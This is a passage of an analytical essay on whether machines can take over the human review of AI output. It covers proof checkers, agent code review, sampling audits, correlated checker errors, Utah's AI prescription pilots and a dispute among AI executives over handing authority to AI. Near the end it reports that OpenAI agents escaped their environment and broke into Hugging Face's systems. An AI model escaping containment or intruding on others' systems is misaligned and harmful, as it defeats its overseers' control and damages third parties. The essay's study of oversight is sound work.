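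Short courses take little enough time to be worth trying. If a 20-hour course let a reviewer who spends six hours a day on reviews handle 10% more of them at the same quality, the reviewer would make up the lost time in about 33 working days. No trial has shown a gain of that size, and if AI output grew by 40% a year, the extra work would cancel the gain in less than four months. Beginners probably have the most to gain, since they know least about AI's errors and benefit most from structure. For experienced reviewers, regular feedback on when they were right to overrule the AI seems more promising than another general course, though it also needs testing.

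## Handing the checking and deciding to machines

Better tools and training let people review more, but AI output can grow faster than either improves. Another solution is to stop requiring a person at every step. On this view, the human bottleneck is a choice, because machines can also check outputs and act on them. This is an objection to premise 4, that machines cannot take over the human steps without losing the value.

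*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents the objection in its most general form. Its economic model assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all the work people do, and that computing power will keep growing. "Bottleneck work" is work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and Restrepo's examples include decision making. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

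A made-up example shows why. Suppose producing an output takes 1 unit of computing power, checking it by machine takes 5, and people can check 100 outputs a day. With 1,000 units a day, a company that insists on human checks gets 100 checked outputs and leaves most of its computing power idle. A company that also lets machines check gets 250, because it can spend 250 units on production and 750 on checking the 150 outputs that people don't have time to check. With 10,000 units a day, the second company gets 1,750 checked outputs, while the first still gets 100.

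Restrepo accepts that some work may lose something without a human touch, but his model assumes that enough extra computing can make up for the loss, which is the point in dispute. That is plausible for a diagnosis but much less so for a jury's verdict, where part of the value is that people reached it. The model also gives no dates. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

### Formal proofs and automated tests

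A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to removing the human check. When it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or how badly. People still have to trust the checker's core, but this is a small program that experts can inspect once and then use for every proof.

A mathematician can rely on the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without reading its 17.4 million lines, but she has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether they express the hypothesis she has in mind. Lean can't check this, because it would also accept a proof of a slightly different and much easier statement. This check was still missing four days after OpenAI released its certified proofs.

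Software has the same gap. A program's specification is a formal statement of what it should do. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts unpaid invoices by amount, and its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company therefore adds that the output must contain exactly the same invoices as the input. An agent writes a new program, and a proof checker confirms that it meets the specification for every possible list. Yet the invoice for $1,000 appears before the one for $250. The proof is valid, but because the company stored the amounts as text, the specification required alphabetical order, in which "1000" comes before "250".

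Although a test doesn't cover every case as a proof does, a test with these two invoices would have exposed the fault, because whoever wrote it would have had to say which invoice should come first. People often find it easier to recognise a wrong answer than to write a rule that excludes every wrong answer, so concrete examples are a good way to check a specification. They help less if the agent writes the tests too, because an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake in the tests.

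Writing a specification takes human time, but people can reuse it. If two hours spent on a specification let a machine check 500 later versions of a program, and a person would have needed 20 minutes to check each one, those two hours replace about 167 hours of human checking. The saving is smaller when every output needs its own specification, and there is none when nobody can write one, for example to define a good corporate strategy.

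Catalini and colleagues call proofs a case of "easy verification", because people can confirm a result is correct without understanding how the AI found it. They contrast proofs with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. A proof checker would not have helped, because the missing knowledge was about how the drug affected patients.

### Agents that review each other's code

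Most AI output has no formal proof, so the next option is to have another AI read it. An AI critic can help a human reviewer, but some teams now let AI review the work without a person. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started an empty software project in late August 2025 and let the coding agent Codex write every line. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users, and agents had opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

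An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then asks other agents for reviews, responds to their comments and repeats the process until they approve the change. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. A million lines spread over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and the team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At five seconds a line, reading them all would have taken each engineer more than three hours a day.

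As output grew, human time remained the limit, now at the testing stage, so the team gave the agents ways to launch the app, operate it and read its logs. Engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they wrote their standards down as rules. Agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Engineers therefore have to record each judgement about good code only once.

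Lopopolo gives no defect rate and no comparison with code that people reviewed, so the project doesn't show how many errors the agents let through. Böckeler (2026) writes in *Harness Engineering* that the measures Lopopolo describes keep the code maintainable, but that the account lacks verification of what the program does. This criticism seems slightly harsh, since the agents run the app and test their own fixes, but Lopopolo doesn't report how well those tests work. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

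Mistakes also do less harm in an internal trial product. The team merges changes quickly because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that reasoning would not suit a payroll program. Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that the team doesn't yet know how coherent such code will remain over several years.

An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic reports that, in a retrospective test, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on its chat site, claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the test doesn't measure what share of all bugs the reviewer catches, because most bugs never cause an incident. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate,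 which matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of these bugs.

Evidence from public projects is less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from coding agents on GitHub that had received comments but no formal verdict. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They closed 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second without merging them.

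Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents can't replace people, but merge rates are weak evidence for that. A good reviewer also stops bad changes, which lowers the merge rate. People may also have ignored the requests they didn't want, leaving those with only automated comments. The researchers examined comments on 98 of the closed requests and found that most contained few keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security flaws. They didn't do the same count for merged requests, so they can't show that poor comments caused the closures. An earlier analysis they cite gives better evidence, since it found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from review agents. None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewers caught.

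### Who checks the checker

Naito objects to machine checking because a fallible checker must itself be checked. If a second AI checks the first, something has to check the second, and so on. The series either never ends or ends with a person, who is the bottleneck again.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so the same regress applies to them. Organisations rely on them anyway because they have some idea of how often those mistakes occur. Organisations can estimate how often an AI checker is wrong by having a person check a random sample of its verdicts.

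Suppose an AI reviewer approves 10,000 outputs a month, and a person needs 20 minutes to check one. Checking them all would take her 3,333 hours, but checking a random sample of 300 would take 100. If she finds 3 errors in the sample, her best estimate is that 1% of the approved outputs are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the volume rises to 100,000 outputs, another sample of 300 gives almost the same precision. Because her checking time doesn't have to grow with the volume of output, sampling is the most serious challenge to the idea that review load must eventually exceed review capacity.

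Sampling measures the error rate but doesn't remove the errors. At 1%, the 100,000 outputs still contain about 1,000 errors. Sampling also requires someone who can recognise an error, and its results apply only to the model tested, so a company that switches to a new model every two months has to measure the error rate again each time. A sample will probably miss very rare errors. If one output in 10,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one.

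A company could try to reduce the errors by adding a second AI checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each misses and r the correlation between their misses:

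share missed by both = m² + r·m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (always the same errors) | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of errors that get through, while a company that wrongly assumed independence would believe it was missing only 1%. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence. In their model, cheap AI checking makes more work look verified while undetected errors build up, but they assume correlated errors are a large problem without measuring them.

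In Anthropic's retrospective test, the reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs that had got past the earlier checks. If it normally misses a much smaller share of bugs, its errors probably overlap heavily with those of the earlier checks. But the company doesn't report the normal rate.

Checkers probably share fewer mistakes when they work from different evidence. Two copies of a model that read the same code are likely to overlook the same flaw, but an agent that runs the program may see the flaw's effects. A company can measure shared mistakes by planting known errors and counting how many both checkers miss.

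### Prescriptions without prior approval

Sampling also lets an AI act before anyone has approved its decision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI treats only adults who aren't pregnant and don't have severe acne, and it can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

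Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. Then, until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages somewhat differently. In its version, two physicians must approve each early prescription, physicians and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time before oversight loosens, and later audits must cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

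Suppose the service reaches 10,000 patients and each review takes 3 minutes. Reviewing every prescription would take the physician 500 hours. With staged oversight, she would spend 25 hours on the first 500 patients and 47.5 hours on a 10% sample of the other 9,500, about 85% less time in total. Patients after the first 100 would not have to wait for her review.

Now suppose that one prescription in 1,000 is harmful. The AI would have a 61% chance of getting through both early stages, which cover the first 500 patients, without writing a harmful prescription. On average, the other 9,500 patients would receive nine or ten harmful prescriptions, and the 10% sample would include about one of them. The physician would see it only after the patient had received it.

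Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect standard. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla Health's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The clinicians may have disagreed with some recommendations that were as good as their own, and agreed with some that were wrong because they looked at the same photograph as the AI and missed the same thing.

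Utah has other safeguards for errors the sample misses. Patients can consult a physician for free at any time. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then returns to full physician review. These measures work best for harms that patients notice, such as a bad rash. Mistakes with acne creams are also seldom dangerous. The policy office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

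The office has also tightened an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The AI could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record on common drugs can't make up for a lack of evidence on rare ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a physician still had to authorise every renewal after about three months, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged it to suspend the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

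In these pilots, every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who may eventually be responsible for thousands of prescriptions she has never seen. The company also has to insure itself against malpractice by its AI. Catalini and colleagues expect such insurance to become a separate product, with companies competing to guarantee the results of AI work. So making someone responsible for AI output doesn't by itself require a person to read all of it. It is less clear whether US law allows the arrangement. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

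### The dispute over delegating decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how far such delegation should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

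The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people will still want to "stay in charge", even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I want people to have the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

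Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", as quoted by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Amodei didn't address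 his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

The companies are more alike than this exchange suggests. They all sell systems that automate more and more work, and all say that people should stay in control. They also compete for customers and public approval, so their statements are poor evidence of what they will do, though the arguments deserve attention regardless of who makes them.

The case for delegating is that human control can lead to more deaths. Suppose an AI chooses the right treatment for 95% of patients and doctors choose it for 90%. Among 10,000 patients, 500 more would get the wrong treatment if doctors decided than if the AI did. Letting doctors overrule the AI may not prevent many of those errors, since people often overrule a better AI when it is right.

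This argument works for treatments and cars because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, and people can count the results. It works much less well for a national budget, because people disagree about what a budget should achieve, so nobody can measure an AI's error rate on it. A more accurate AI can't settle what a society should want, just as a proof checker can't choose the right specification. So Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, but the boundary is unclear. For example, an AI that designs cancer drugs may also have to choose which cancers to work on first.

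Consent also differs between the two kinds of decision. Patients in Utah choose to use the acne service and can ask for a physician instead. Citizens can't opt out of a tax system, so they can consent to an AI's role in it only through elections and laws. That process is slow, but bypassing it to decide faster would remove the consent that makes the decision legitimate.

The most serious argument for human control is that people who give it up might not be able to take it back. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes much of the AI industry silently expects machines to take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years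 "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If so, people would still have the formal power to overrule the machines but wouldn't know when to use it.

An AI might also act against the people who use it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An error rate measured on ordinary work does little to predict such behaviour. Anthropic worries that rare faults of this kind could compound if models build their own successors, and Amodei wants people to keep supervising that process.

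Utah can end a pilot at any time, and its physicians can go back to writing every prescription themselves. A larger handover would be reversible only if enough people could still do the work, which is less likely if AI has replaced the practice that builds their skills.

People can stay in charge of a project and slow it down less if they keep only some of the decisions. Suppose choosing the project's aims and deciding whether to continue take 5% of the time spent on it, and approving individual steps takes another 20%. If people keep both and machines do everything else instantly, Amdahl's law limits the project to 4 times its old speed. If machines also take over the approvals, the limit rises to 20 times.
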